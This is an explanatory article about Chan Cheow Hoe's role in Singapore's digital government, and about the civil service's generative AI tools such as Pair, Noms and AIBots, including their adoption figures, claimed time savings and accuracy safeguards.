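# Chan Cheow Hoe on generative AI tools for Singapore's civil servants

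## Who is Chan Cheow Hoe, and what was his part in the government's AI tools?

Chan Cheow Hoe is a technology executive who was Singapore's Government Chief Digital Technology Officer from November 2018 until, it appears, May 2024. The holder of that post advises the government on digital technology and heads its technology profession. During Chan's last year and a half in the post, Singapore began giving its officials tools built on generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or code in response to a request. The best known is Pair, a government chatbot with a set of writing aids. Chan spoke publicly about generative AI in government in May 2023, but for most of that year and a half he was a government-wide adviser, and other people ran Pair.

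Pair passes an officer's request to a large language model (LLM), which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A model that predicts well enough can draft a letter, summarise a report or answer a question, since each task amounts to continuing a text plausibly. But the model may also produce a plausible statement that is wrong or has no source, such as a reference to a regulation that does not exist. Engineers call this a hallucination. It can't be distinguished from a correct answer by its wording, so the officer has to check the answer to find the error.

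Pair's users are public officers, the roughly 150,000 employees of Singapore's ministries and statutory boards. A statutory board is an agency that Parliament creates by law for a particular function. Civil servants, strictly speaking, are the smaller group who work in the ministries and the organs of state. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event* that about a third of all public officers regularly use Pair.

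### Policy in one office, engineering in another

At the start of 2023, two units under the Prime Minister's Office shared the work of digital government. The Smart Nation and Digital Government Office (SNDGO) planned and coordinated policy, while the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), a statutory board, designed, built and ran the systems. Together they formed the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group (Chan and Miller, 2023, *Creating the Capacity for Digital Government*). Steven Miller, an emeritus professor of information systems, had interviewed Chan for a United Nations video series.

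The government created GovTech in October 2016 and moved it from the communications ministry to the Prime Minister's Office in May 2017. SNDGO took over a digital directorate from the finance ministry, a technology policy department from the communications ministry and the existing Smart Nation Programme Office, according to GovInsider's *Singapore appoints Puthucheary as GovTech Minister, Agency moves to Prime Minister's Office*. The two units also shared a senior official, Joseph Leong. He was the group's permanent secretary (top civil servant) and became chairman of GovTech's board in April 2022, according to *New Board Chairman Appointed to GovTech* (2022) from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, today's digital ministry.

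In practice, the engineers often had to wait for the policy office to finish its work. When GovTech opened in 2016, data rules still barred nearly all internal government work from commercial cloud services. GovTech and SNDGO first had to decide which processes could run on a private company's servers, whether the data had to stay in Singapore, and when the government needed physical control of the machines.

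GovTech was by far the larger employer of engineers. In early 2023 it had about 3,600 staff, a third of them in product development, product management and core digital technology. It served more than 60 ministries and agencies, though the defence, home affairs and health ministries kept their own large technology units.

Open Government Products (OGP), the team within GovTech that made Pair, began work on the chatbot about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In mid-2023, Chan's office was in SNDGO rather than GovTech, so its connection to Pair was indirect.

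### Chan's posts and what they let him do

Chan came from banking and consulting, where he had been a head of IT at Citi and a partner at Ernst & Young. He had a master's degree from Wharton. On 1 April 2014 he became Government Chief Information Officer at the Infocomm Development Authority, the agency that then ran government technology. He oversaw central IT systems and infrastructure and new digital services for citizens and businesses, according to the World Economic Forum's *Chan Cheow-Hoe*. The government split the authority in two in 2016. Chan and Jacqueline Poh, who later became managing director of the Economic Development Board, formed GovTech from scattered technology teams, according to iTnews Asia's *Chan Cheow Hoe takes up advisory role in EDB*. Chan became GovTech's deputy chief executive.

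Chan took the government-wide post of Government Chief Digital Technology Officer on 1 November 2018. MDDI's *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group appoints Government Chief Digital Technology Officer* (2018) lists his duties as heading the profession of government technology engineers, advising the government, leading the development of its digital infrastructure and technical talent, and overseeing platforms that agencies could share. He reported directly to the group's permanent secretary. He also remained deputy chief executive of GovTech, and in that role he oversaw product management and development. The biography in World Bank's *Cheow Hoe Chan* also separates the two jobs, and places the teams behind the National Digital Identity under the GovTech one.

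Chan thought the combination was unusual and valuable. In CIO's 2019 article *How the Singaporean government is making digital transformation work*, Chan, who had a staff of about 700, contrasted himself with technology chiefs abroad who worked on policy and strategy but lacked the people to carry anything out.

Other sources give earlier dates for his 2018 title. O'Reilly's *Cheow Hoe Chan*, a chapter in the book *Digital Government Excellence* (2022), dates it to 2014, the year he became chief information officer. GovTech's *8 insights from Singapore's Government Chief Digital Techology Officer*, a write-up of a talk he gave in April 2018, gives him the title seven months before the appointment. The official announcement is the more reliable source for the date.

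In February 2023 he left GovTech, the one of his two posts that came with a workforce, and kept his government-wide post at SNDGO. He became a senior adviser to the Economic Development Board, the agency that courts foreign investment, to attract global technology companies and talent. He remarked on LinkedIn that three roles would leave him no time to sleep. He also wrote that a leader proves himself by building a team good enough to make him redundant.

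Chang Sau Sheong, a software engineer from the state investment company Temasek, took over as deputy chief executive for product and engineering, according to iTnews Asia's *GovTech gets new Deputy Chief Executive*. GovTech (2023) announced that Goh Wei Boon, the head of a government centre that develops technology for security needs, would become its chief executive soon afterwards, on 1 June.

### What the dates mean for Pair

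Pair was at most a couple of months old when Chan left GovTech's management. During that overlap, he was the deputy chief executive responsible for products at GovTech, where OGP had started the work. The official notices and biographies that describe his career credit him with the digital identity system and GovTech's engineering teams, but none of them mentions Pair. He may have known of the work or encouraged it, but these sources don't establish that he founded or managed it.

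From February 2023 onwards, Chang was responsible for product and engineering at GovTech, and Chan had no management post there. Chan remained an adviser and head of profession, and kept a remit over shared infrastructure. He and GovTech's management answered by separate routes to the same permanent secretary, so he still had some influence. But his job did not include deciding what Pair should do or when more officers should get it.

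Chan's remit better fitted another government AI project, the AI Government Cloud Cluster, which was shared infrastructure from his own office. SNDGO and Google Cloud launched the cluster on 31 May 2023 as a dedicated cloud environment in which agencies could develop AI applications, according to MDDI's *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence Government Cloud Cluster* (2023). The Edge Singapore lists Chan among the speakers at the Google Cloud summit where the launch took place.

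He was still in the post that December, by which time the group had become the Smart Nation Group. The host of an AWS podcast episode introduced him by the same title, and Metacast's *Bypassing Bureaucracy to Innovate Through Digital Transformation* (2024) dates that episode to 9 April 2024. The evidence for when he left is weaker. According to a directory profile, The Org's *cheow hoe chan*, he held both the government-wide post and the Economic Development Board role until May 2024 and has been a director at Google since June 2024. The profile wrongly gives February 2016 as the start of the government-wide post, so its other dates may also be unreliable, though nothing else contradicts the end date. If the profile is right, Chan joined Google about a year after speaking at its cloud event, which is relevant to how one reads his remarks there.

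By November 2025 Goh Wei Boon was both Government Chief Digital Technology Officer and GovTech's chief executive, according to the programme for GovTech's Innovation Day that year. One person again held both the adviser's post and a management post at GovTech, as Chan had until February 2023.

### What he argued for before generative AI

Chan's best-known theme was that a government must be able to build software in order to buy it well. Singapore had trained its own computer staff in the 1980s and then handed the work to contractors. By 2010, about 90 per cent of its spending on IT operations went to outside vendors, by Chan and Miller's figure. "We were just a buyer," Chan said in GovInsider's *Singapore’s Permanent Revolution*, an interview from about 2016. Project managers had become contract managers, and with no one involved who knew the technology, officials proposed schemes such as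 joining the core systems of 15 agencies, which in his experience never worked. In ZDNet's *Singapore reinstalling technical knowledge to keep vendors honest*, he likewise complained that a government that outsources everything ends up "delivering vendors" and no technology.

His remedy was small teams of government engineers. Accounts differ on whether he started the first one. GovInsider credits him with starting a unit of eight people after he arrived in 2014, while the article he wrote with Miller traces the effort to a team of about seven in 2010, before he joined. The team had more than a hundred people by the end of 2015. Chan said that projects used to take three or four years and cost millions, and that the team could finish them in three or four months, sometimes for under a hundred thousand dollars. These figures are his own and compare simple apps with large systems, so they probably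 overstate the improvement. He still wanted to use vendors, but he had government programmers work alongside theirs and kept the source code, so that his staff could maintain the software and judge later bids.

He also wanted ideas to fail early and cheaply. Under a GovTech scheme called Whitespace, staff with a promising idea typically got three months and up to S$50,000 to build a working prototype. If it met a real need and looked feasible, they got another six months and S$100,000. In AWS's *Bypassing Bureaucracy to Innovate Through Digital Transformation*, the 2024 podcast interview, Chan said the most important stage came next, when the team had to find an agency willing to adopt the product and share its cost.

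His example there was an app for cardiac arrests. Ambulances could not cross the city fast enough at peak hours, and a junior developer suggested alerting trained volunteers nearby. Three people wrote the app in about four months. It began with around a hundred volunteers and had about 130,000 by the time he told the story.

Small teams alone could not serve a whole government, though, so Chan pressed for shared platforms. "When everything is bespoke, you can't scale," he said in GovInsider's *How can Singapore’s GovTech stay Number One?*, an interview from early 2020. His usual example was Singpass, the national login, which agencies can use for new online services instead of building their own identity checks. GovTech also built one grants system with adjustable rules instead of a separate system for each scheme. Data had also been duplicated, with as many as 20 copies of a resident's address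 across government databases, until officials made one agency the owner of each kind of record and shared its updates with the others.

Chan advocated using commercial cloud services, with conditions. He expected to move about 70 per cent of eligible government systems onto them, and in 2024 he said that the government had done so. In *Inside the Singapore government's cloud journey*, a December 2023 interview in Computer Weekly, he described three requirements that were not negotiable. Critical and private data had to stay in Singapore, a legal requirement, so that laws such as the Official Secrets Act would apply to it. The links between the government's own machines and the cloud had to be secure. Every deployment had to meet a baseline of security, because a badly configured cloud system is easy to attack. He had told GovInsider in 2020 that providers could not use the government's data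 commercially, and that he would leave any provider that did.

Chan was sceptical that more isolation is always better. At GovTech's Stack developer conference, while he was still deputy chief executive, he argued that a cloud cut off from the internet is very secure but expensive, and loses the outside services that made it worth having. Computer Weekly's *Inside Singapore’s public sector IT strategy* reports that he thought it sensible to know the risks well and accept them explicitly. A chatbot that sends officers' text to a commercial language model involves the same trade-off.

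None of this was about generative AI. He came closest in these years near the end of his article with Miller, which warns that people will not succeed with "hot" new technology, such as machine learning, if they are unclear about what they are trying to do for their users. Chan and Miller wrote that even a team that adopts such technology only to build its own skills needs to know how it will set its target and measure its progress.

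## What did Chan say about generative AI in government?

Chan's only known talk on generative AI in government was at the Google Cloud Singapore Summit on 31 May 2023. He named cloud computing and generative AI as the most important technology shifts, and argued that the government had good reason to try something new. According to press accounts, he spent most of the talk on cloud. The accounts include no example of a task he wanted a language model to do, and no figure for what one might save.

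The fullest account is ZDNET's *Singapore puts AI on the cloud to boost public sector deployment*. Lim's shorter piece for The Edge Singapore, *SNDGO and Google Cloud to accelerate AI adoption in public sector*, adds two points. Both reporters paraphrased Chan almost throughout, so the wording is mostly theirs, and he may have made his points in a different order. Yeo's GovInsider article on the summit, *Singapore partners with Google Cloud to accelerate national AI strategy*, includes a photograph of Chan with Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat and Google executives but does not quote him.

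### The case for moving quickly

According to ZDNET, Chan said people now wanted to know how digital services affected the environment and their own security, and more of them were exposed to cyberattacks. He also said investors wanted to see results and businesses had to work harder for every dollar. He thought these pressures called for a new approach to technology, with key roles for cloud and AI. Alongside cloud, he mentioned software as a service, which means renting finished software over the internet.

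The government had begun moving its systems to commercial cloud services about seven years earlier. Chan said the move mattered for cost and for access to the best technology in the world. He said organisations that stayed off the cloud risked running custom-built applications that could not grow quickly and took longer to reach users. In 2020, he had made much the same complaint.

In his strongest claim, reported by Lim, Chan credited the government with recognising that slow adoption of technology would set it back by a decade. He again used the commercial cloud as his example, and added that industry and regulators had to work together. In Lim's account, he was talking about technology in general rather than generative AI specifically.

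Chan concluded from this that there was a compelling case for doing something new, and he pointed to the government's efforts to increase its use of AI and cloud. He seems to have meant that the government should adopt AI the way it had adopted cloud, though neither reporter reports him saying so explicitly.

### The obstacles he named

Chan said that Singapore's public sector, like many organisations, still depended on legacy systems, old software that is hard to change or connect to anything newer. It was also short of people with the right technical skills, and its policies had not caught up with the growing use of cloud computing. He warned that unless Singapore fixed these problems, any progress could bring larger setbacks.

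Chan also said that more people cared about trust and safety than a couple of years earlier. An online service that went down for an hour would now make headlines. Because technology reached into every part of daily life, he said, the government had to protect citizens and keep its systems trustworthy, or nobody would want to use them.

Chan said that a new version of Government on Commercial Cloud (GCC), the platform through which agencies use commercial cloud services, would have tighter security so that more confidential and critical systems could run on it.

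These are all limits of institutions and infrastructure. Neither reporter mentions Chan discussing failures of the language models themselves, such as hallucination. Others at the summit did raise the problem. Aditya Thareja of Jiva, an agricultural company whose app diagnoses crop diseases from photographs, told journalists that his firm wanted to keep hallucinations to a small percentage because it was especially keen to avoid giving farmers wrong advice. Jiva therefore trained its model only on data it had vetted. Vincent Loy, who led technology at Singapore's central bank, spoke about data privacy and sovereignty, and said the bank was working with industry on a framework for responsible AI. Chan may have discussed these issues in remarks that the reporters left out.

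### The AI Government Cloud Cluster

The AI project presented that day was the AI Government Cloud Cluster (AGCC), which Chan's office launched with Google Cloud. Google hosts it in Singapore, and from June 2023 agencies could use it through GCC 2.0, the second version of the government's cloud platform. The government also opened it to researchers and hoped it would help local AI startups.

In its launch announcement, MDDI described the hardware as Google's A2 machines, which run on Nvidia A100 graphics processors. These chips do many calculations at once, which training a large model requires. Agencies that did not want to train a model from scratch could adapt one from a repository of ready-made models from Google, other companies and open-source projects. Some of these models summarise or translate text, while others hold a conversation, transcribe speech, make images, or write and fix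 code.

Google also supplied tools that let staff with limited technical skills build a chatbot or a search service. The controls let an agency restrict access, moderate content and use human feedback to improve a model. An agency could also trace the sources behind a model's output to check for bias or a breach of regulations. Tracing sources might also help an officer catch a hallucination, though MDDI presented it as a remedy for bias. The announcement contains no test results for any of the controls.

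The cluster addressed some of Chan's complaints better than others. It did not replace any legacy system, but builder tools reduce the skill needed to build a first application, and Google agreed to design and run training with GovTech, open to all public officers. Siew (2023) reported in *Singapore sets up AI sandboxes with Google Cloud to boost adoption* that agencies could train models on their own databases without exposing the data to the outside world.

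Siew also reported that Google was the only company approved to offer AI services through the cluster, although GCC also carried Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. But Google was not the government's only AI provider. In MDDI's February 2023 reply to Parliament about Pair, *Implication if civil servants use ChatGPT*, Janil Puthucheary, the minister in charge of GovTech, said that the government had an agreement with Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, to keep government information confidential.

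Accounts differ on what the cluster did for Pair. Lim reported that, according to Sherie Ng, Google Cloud's country director for Singapore, OGP was already using PaLM, Google's large language model at the time, to power the chatbot. OGP's software sent requests to PaLM through Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI applications. MDDI wrote only that OGP had connected its systems to Vertex AI and was "exploring" the use of Google's models in Pair, and Google Cloud (2023) published the same wording. ZDNET also reported that GovTech was looking into using language models from the cluster in Pair. Most likely, the connection worked and OGP was trying PaLM out. None of these sources attributes any statement about the link to Chan.

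### What he said afterwards

Chan kept his government-wide post for about another year and continued to speak in public, mainly about cloud security. On 23 August 2023 Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced Dedicated Local Zones, which are cloud facilities reserved for particular customers. Singapore's digital government group was the first customer. GovInsider's *Singapore’s Smart Nation and Digital Government Group first to tap on AWS* quotes Chan, as Government Chief Digital Technology Officer, from the AWS blog. He said that the group had helped AWS define and build the zones to meet the group's strict requirements for isolating data. The zones offered the kind of protection for confidential work that he had called for in May, though they came from one of Google's competitors.

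He explained the thinking to Computer Weekly at AWS's re:Invent conference late that year, while in the same post. Cloud infrastructure was "kind of like a black box", he said, and the government needed to see more of how it ran before trusting it with critical systems. He wanted to know how long those systems would keep running if a shutdown cut them off from the internet. Agencies now had three choices: ordinary commercial services for speed, GCC if the location of data mattered, and Dedicated Local Zones for the most sensitive work. He also said the government would have problems if it did not train its vendors fast enough.

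In the AWS podcast of April 2024, when he still held the same post, Chan advised other governments to secure the support of senior leaders and to build their own technical ability, which he had long argued for. He gave figures only for the results of the cloud migration and the cardiac arrest app.

None of these later statements is about generative AI, and no published comment from Chan about Pair has been found so far. He may have discussed it inside government or at events that nobody wrote up. The venues also help explain the gap, since every known statement he made from the May summit onwards appeared at a cloud company's event or in its media, where cloud was the natural subject.

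GovTech's engineers were also speaking publicly about AI. GovTech's *Keynote Presentations* (2023), the programme of an AI conference, does not list Chan among the keynote speakers. They were Chang Sau Sheong, who had taken over Chan's GovTech job, Jason See, the head of GovTech's data science and AI division, and Michael Zeller of Temasek, whose subject was generative AI.

### Does the case for cloud carry over to language models?

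Chan had several years of results for cloud. In ITPro's *Singapore's government cloud saves country 50% in hosting costs*, Janil Puthucheary said a cost-benefit study found that the government had saved around 50 per cent of its hosting costs, with about 60 per cent of eligible systems moved to the cloud. That share was 66 per cent at the time of Chan's talk and, according to Goh (2024) in *Opening Remarks*, 79 per cent by December 2023. These figures support Chan's claim that the move saved money, though hosting is only part of what a system costs.

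He offered nothing comparable for language models, and the savings from cloud are a poor guide to what they might save. Providers usually charge for a model by the amount of text it processes, so the bill grows with use. Any saving would come from officers' time, and an officer who drafts a letter in five minutes but spends twenty checking it may have saved none. Finding out would require measuring the time spent on both drafting and checking in real work.

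The argument about access applies well to generative AI. In 2023 the companies with the most capable models mostly kept them on their own or their partners' machines and let customers use them over the internet. An agency that refused commercial cloud services would have had to use weaker models that it could download. But access through one supplier brings a risk that Chan himself had described at GovTech's Stack conference. Computer Weekly reported him as saying that the more closely a developer fits an application to one provider's services, the more likely the application is to succeed and the harder it is to leave that provider.

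It is less clear that a slow start with chatbots would set a government back ten years. Cloud migration is slow because engineers have to move or rewrite systems one at a time, so a government that starts late stays behind for years. A general-purpose chatbot spreads much faster. About 80 per cent of public officers had used Pair's chatbot by November 2025, according to MDDI (2025), less than three years after OGP began work on it. A government that waited a year to test such a tool could probably have caught up, and would have started with better models. Chan's warning is more plausible for AI that has to draw on an agency's own records, because the legacy systems and skill shortages he complained of slow that work too.

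The comparison with cloud is most likely to mislead on security. Isolating a model can keep confidential text from leaking and may ease Chan's worry about the black box, but it does not make the model's answers more accurate. Wrong answers are also harder to notice than the failures Chan described, such as a service going down for an hour, because the chatbot appears to be working normally.

The MP Tan Wu Meng asked whether the government would develop its own AI so that private firms would not have to process officers' requests, according to MDDI's *MCI's response to PQ on Regulations on Input Prompts*, from January 2024. The ministry replied that it took a "risk-managed approach" to language models.

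Chan's point about trust applies to wrong answers at least as much as to downtime. GovInsider's *ChatGPT and the public service* describes accountability and legitimacy as particular concerns when a government uses AI. In MDDI's *Public service will manage risks of using AI*, the government promised in July 2023 to be "extra careful" with language models in services that deal with the public.

GovTech was already taking that care with Vica, the chatbot it was introducing on agency websites. Siew reported that month that Vica used AI to work out what a person was asking, then gave an answer the agency had approved in advance. GovTech executives said it could answer about 90 per cent of relevant questions. Because people had written the answers, Vica could not hallucinate one, but it also could not answer a question nobody had prepared for. This method would not work for Pair, which has to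 write something new for each officer.

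## What do the tools do, and how many officers use them?

Pair began in January 2023 as a plug-in for Word documents. Five people at Open Government Products (OGP) built it during Hack for Public Good, a month each year when staff drop their regular duties to try out ideas, and then turned it into a chatbot. OGP's *Pioneering AI Solutions for Public Good* and the United Nations Development Programme's article *Pairing with AI for Public Sector Impact in Singapore* (2024) both describe these origins. By September 2024, a team of seven ran the whole set of tools. Chan had argued for years for small government teams like this one, though neither account mentions him.

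### How Pair works for an officer

Officers use Pair Chat, a language model chat tool on the Pair website, to summarise, translate, draft, write code and try out ideas. They log in with government credentials on a government-issued device, according to GovTech's *Pair*. Some government machines have no internet connection, so OGP also built Pair Intern, which takes questions and files by email and replies the same way. About 1,100 officers were using it by March 2024.

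Open Government Products (OGP) has changed the models behind its tools several times. The version of Pair Chat it built between April and June 2023 could use both OpenAI's models, through Microsoft's Azure service, and Google's PaLM, according to OGP's quarterly notes. The notes confirm the PaLM connection that Google described that May, but don't include how many requests went through it. OGP moved Pair Intern to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at the end of 2023 and upgraded Pair to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the third quarter of 2024. The notes stop at the end of 2024, and OGP has probably changed models again since.

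Puthucheary (2023) said in *STACKx Data & AI 2023 (Opening Remarks)* that the government's confidentiality agreement with Azure OpenAI lets officers put fairly sensitive material into Pair without worrying that the company will retain it. UNDP also reported that cloud providers do not log this material.

GovTech also says Pair's models are trained on data adapted to Singapore's government, but does not explain the training. OGP's notes record only switches between commercial models. Most of Pair's local knowledge therefore probably comes from the instructions and documents that OGP and the officers supply.

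Officers supply instructions and reference documents mainly through custom assistants. An officer sets up an assistant once and shares it with colleagues, who no longer have to explain the task each time. Human resources teams have built assistants that answer policy questions, and Singapore General Hospital has one that guides doctors on giving antibiotics around surgery, according to *Empowering Singapore's public officers with AI* by Open Government Products (OGP). Another feature, batch jobs, applies one request to thousands of texts. The National Heart Centre uses it on clinical notes. In its latest quarterly update, OGP added web search and a connection to agencies' Microsoft SharePoint files.

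### Writing minutes with Noms

Pair's meeting-minutes tool, Noms, is named after the civil service term "Notes of Meetings". Open Government Products says a set of minutes can take an officer from a few hours to a full working day. With Noms, the officer uploads an audio recording and the agenda, according to the organisation's *Drafting meeting minutes is too time consuming*. The software transcribes the speech, and a language model drafts minutes in the government's usual format. The officer then edits the draft, with more AI help if needed, looks up the relevant parts of the transcript and exports the document.

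The transcript may contain a misheard figure, and the model may record a decision that nobody made at the meeting. The officer can catch an invented decision by comparing the draft with the transcript, but has to remember the meeting or replay the recording to catch a misheard figure.

OGP says Noms saves 112 minutes on each set of meeting minutes, and GovTech says pilot users reported saving about half their time. Together, these figures imply that a set used to take about three and three-quarter hours and now takes just under two. UNDP reported that Noms produces one in under an hour. That could fit with the other figures if the hour covers only the draft and the officer spends the rest of the time editing and checking, but none of these sources explains what was timed.

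The 112 minutes may also be an old estimate. The same figure appears on *Pair Noms*, an earlier product page from Open Government Products (OGP), but OGP has since updated the number of meeting hours processed from 1,447 to 1,714 and the quality rating from 3.4 to 4.1 out of 5. According to UNDP, the team wrote its own criteria for good government minutes and scored drafts against them, but UNDP does not list the criteria or the scores. OGP still labels Noms a pilot.

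### AIBots and SmartCompose

AIBots is a separate GovTech product that does a similar job to Pair's custom assistants. An officer with no technical training can build a working chatbot in 15 minutes by writing instructions and uploading documents such as operating procedures, according to *Generating Momentum for AI Adoption in the Public Service* (2025), an article in the Civil Service College's journal, ETHOS. When someone asks the bot a question, the software searches the documents for relevant passages and sends them to the language model with the question. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a bot answer from documents that were not in the model's training data, such as an agency's internal leave policy. The answer will still be wrong if the search picks the wrong passage or the document is out of date.

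Roy Choudhury reports in *Government's role important to ensure use of AI for public good* that Chang Sau Sheong counted 16,000 active AIBots users in 97 agencies in late 2024. GovTech's *AIBots* lists 12,000 bots and a million messages between August 2024 and February 2025. That is about three messages per bot per week. Popular bots must have taken a large share, so most of the others probably saw little use. According to MDDI, officers had created more than 20,000 bots by November 2025.

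GovTech's *Public Sector Transformation Awards 2026* (2026) gives a later figure of 22,000 officers, but that figure also includes people who built case-management systems with another tool, OwnselfGather.

SmartCompose has the narrower purpose of helping staff at the Housing and Development Board (HDB), the public housing agency, answer emails from the public. According to ETHOS, GovTech engineers met HDB officers in early 2023, and the officers first asked for live translation at service counters and a better way to match buyers and sellers of resale flats. The engineers thought these problems affected only a few departments and did not necessarily need AI. Email was a bigger problem. Queries were moving from counters to email, most were alike, and each still took a long time to answer. Many other agencies had the same problem, so a tool that worked at HDB might be useful elsewhere.

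SmartCompose drafts a reply from a selected database of HDB information and policies, and masks personal details in the correspondence. The customer service officer remains responsible for the final reply. A model can misread a correct policy or apply it to the wrong case, so ETHOS overstates the tool's reliability when it claims that the fixed database ensures "error-free" communication. The article doesn't report an error rate or how much faster HDB now replies.

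### How many officers use Pair

Officials have counted Pair's users in several ways, and the press has sometimes presented different kinds of counts together. Abdullah (2025), in *More Public Officers Using AI Chatbot to Enhance Productivity*, reported two counts from the same week, one from the minister and one from her ministry, and dated Chang's figures for Pair to October 2024. GovTech supplied the "more than half" in The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers*, a reprint from The Straits Times. The latest count, in Open Government Products' *Pair*, is for a third quarter without a year, probably July to September 2026 given the 2026 copyright date and the size of the number.

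| Date | Who gave the figure | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Puthucheary | About 4,000 registered users |
| Undated, probably late 2023 | GovTech | Over 11,000 users in the first two months; over 4,500 active weekly |
| September 2024 | UNDP | Over 60,000 registered; more than 20,000 active weekly |
| October 2024 | Chang, reported by Roy Choudhury | 55,000 users in 148 agencies, half of them active |
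| May 2025 | Teo and her ministry, reported by Abdullah | About 50,000 regular users; about 100,000 users in all |
| November 2025 | MDDI | About 80% of 150,000 officers had used Pair Chat |
| June 2026 | GovTech, reported by The Star | More than half of 150,000 officers use Pair regularly |
| Third quarter, apparently 2026 | Open Government Products | 94,559 active monthly, down 4% on the previous quarter |

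GovTech counts its 11,000 users from a "trial launch". By the end of June 2023, OGP had tested Pair with seven agencies and then with 5,000 officers, and only about 4,000 people had registered by mid-July. The two months therefore probably began when OGP opened Pair to all officers, between July and September.

The share of officers using the tools depends heavily on how users are counted. Chang's 55,000 users were 37 per cent of a workforce of 150,000, but only half of them, 27,500 or 18 per cent of the workforce, were active. Teo's 50,000 regular users were a third of the workforce, and her ministry's 100,000 were two-thirds. The 80 per cent in November 2025 comes to 120,000 people who had used Pair Chat at least once, including any who asked a single question in 2023 as well as those who use Pair every day.

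Open Government Products' *Empowering officers with Pair Chat* reports 78,517 monthly active users. A product case study, *Why 78,500 Officers Choose Pair Chat Over ChatGPT*, dates that figure to the third quarter of 2025. If that date is right, about a third of the officers who had tried Pair did not use it in a given month that quarter.

Regular use has nevertheless grown a great deal. If Chang's "active" meant active in a month, the number of monthly users more than tripled in about two years, to about 63 per cent of the workforce. That percentage may be slightly too high, because in 2024 OGP also opened Pair to SingHealth, a group of public hospitals and clinics whose staff may not be counted in the 150,000. The 4 per cent fall in the latest quarter is too small to show whether use has peaked.

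### Do the tools save time?

Almost all the evidence comes from the organisations that build the tools. UNDP reported an estimated 46 per cent saving in time spent on administrative tasks in 2024. In its annual report for the year to March 2025, GovTech put the saving at 50 minutes per task for coding, writing and data analysis. OGP's latest estimate is 75 minutes per task, or 1.51 million hours a month across the government.

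The 1.51 million hours come to 16 hours a month for each of the 94,559 active users, or about two working days. This implies that the average user does about 13 tasks a month with Pair and saves 75 minutes on each. That is hard to reconcile with OGP's remark that most officers use AI only for basic tasks like search and rewriting, since rewriting an email seldom takes 75 minutes even without AI. OGP does not explain how it makes the estimate. If it asks officers, they have to guess how long a task would have taken without Pair, and they may leave out the time they spent checking the output.

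Figures for narrower tasks are easier to believe. GovTech reports that Transcribe, its speech-to-text tool, cut the time agents at government call centres spent documenting each call by 72 per cent, or about 99 seconds, which implies a drop from about 137 seconds to 38. A call centre can time a short, repeated task like this, though GovTech does not describe the comparison. Nurses at KKH, a women's and children's hospital, built a chatbot on Pair for questions about a treatment protocol, alongside a calculator that works out doses from a child's weight. In GovInsider's *What happens when you give frontline workers a government AI platform*, a nurse says that calculating a dose now takes seconds instead of minutes. But that saving seems to come from the calculator, which does not need a language model.

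A better test would randomly assign officers to do the same task with or without Pair, time both groups, including the time they spend checking their work, and have judges score the results without knowing who had used it. Neither OGP nor GovTech describes such a test alongside these figures. Chan and Miller wrote in 2023 that teams adopting new technology should know how they will measure their progress. OGP publishes its measurements every quarter, including unflattering ones, which is more than many governments do, but it does not explain how it arrived at the most important one.

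Pair may well be worth its cost even if OGP's estimate of the time it saves is far too high. OGP spent $2.95 million on Pair in the latest quarter, or $10.40 a month for each active user. If an hour of an officer's time costs the government $35, Pair covers its cost once it saves the average user 18 minutes a month, about a fiftieth of OGP's estimate. This calculation leaves out the cost of any errors that officers fail to catch.

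The use counts don't settle the question either, since agencies have reasons to raise them. ETHOS reports that the government publishes a leaderboard of the agencies that use AI most, and that the Central Provident Fund Board, which runs the national pension savings scheme, set Pair to open automatically in its staff's browsers. Opening Pair automatically may be a sensible way to introduce it, but it makes a high count weaker evidence that officers find it useful, particularly if OGP counts anyone who opens the site as active. User ratings are more direct evidence, though a satisfied user may have missed a mistake in the reply. In the latest quarter, officers gave Pair Chat 4.1 out of 5, up from 3.7.

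### The AI Assistant Desk

GovTech is developing a suite called the AI Assistant Desk, which its chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, says will give every officer a secure personal digital assistant. The Star reported that some officers were testing it in June 2026 and that GovTech planned a wider release later that year. The suite is for AI agents, systems that work out the steps of a task and carry them out with other software. For example, Pair Chat can draft a meeting invitation, but an agent could also check everyone's calendars for a free time and send the invitation. GovTech is adding a registry of agents and rules that agencies can adjust.

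GovTech may buy the assistant rather than build it. In May 2026 Goh told an industry audience that GovTech was evaluating commercial products for general officers because the market was moving so fast, according to GovInsider's *GovTech Singapore's platform helps agencies find the right tools*. Some civil servants had already tried Microsoft's Copilot by early 2025. Goh does not explain in published remarks whether the new assistant would replace Pair or work alongside it. In October 2026 the government was still running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

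## What can go wrong, and what safeguards were set?

On 28 February 2023, when Pair was less than two months old, MP Yip Hon Weng asked which reports civil servants would still write entirely by themselves, and how the government would validate the accuracy of those written with ChatGPT's help. Janil Puthucheary said in a reply published by MDDI that the government would protect its data through contracts and technical measures, and that the officer would be responsible for the text. Officials repeated both points afterwards. These concerns were about language models and the people using them, whereas the limits Chan named that May were old systems, scarce skills and outdated policies.

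### False or unsourced text

Puthucheary told Yip that civil servants who used Pair were still directly responsible for policy decisions and for making their documents relevant, accurate and appropriate. He did not describe how they should check for accuracy. He also promised a pilot with several agencies before any wider release.

At the start of May 2023, the communications ministry, MDDI's predecessor, emailed all civil servants guidelines on tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Bing. Officers had to vet AI-generated work for accuracy and compliance with copyright law, according to The Straits Times' *Public officers allowed to use ChatGPT and other AI* (2023). People building apps for the government were to test them for accuracy and robustness. In MDDI's *MCI Response to PQ on Ensuring Development and Maintenance of Ethical AI* (2023), the ministry summarised the guidelines by saying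 that officers are accountable for their work and must fact-check what the AI writes.

How well officers can check the output depends on the task. They can compare a summary with the original, though a missing caveat is harder to notice than an invented sentence. If they ask an open question, they have no original to compare the answer with and may have to do the research anyway.

In a July 2023 commentary carried by GovInsider, Ong Li Min and Jason Grant Allen of Singapore Management University's Centre for AI and Data Governance worried that the number of "facts" to check would rise steeply, many of them with no human author. They accepted that a model could summarise a text or draft a decision letter, but thought the technology at the time was unfit to work out which law applied to a case, let alone decide an application. Pair ran on GPT-3.5 that month and has since moved to much stronger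 models, so this assessment of the technology is out of date. Officers still have to check what the stronger models write.

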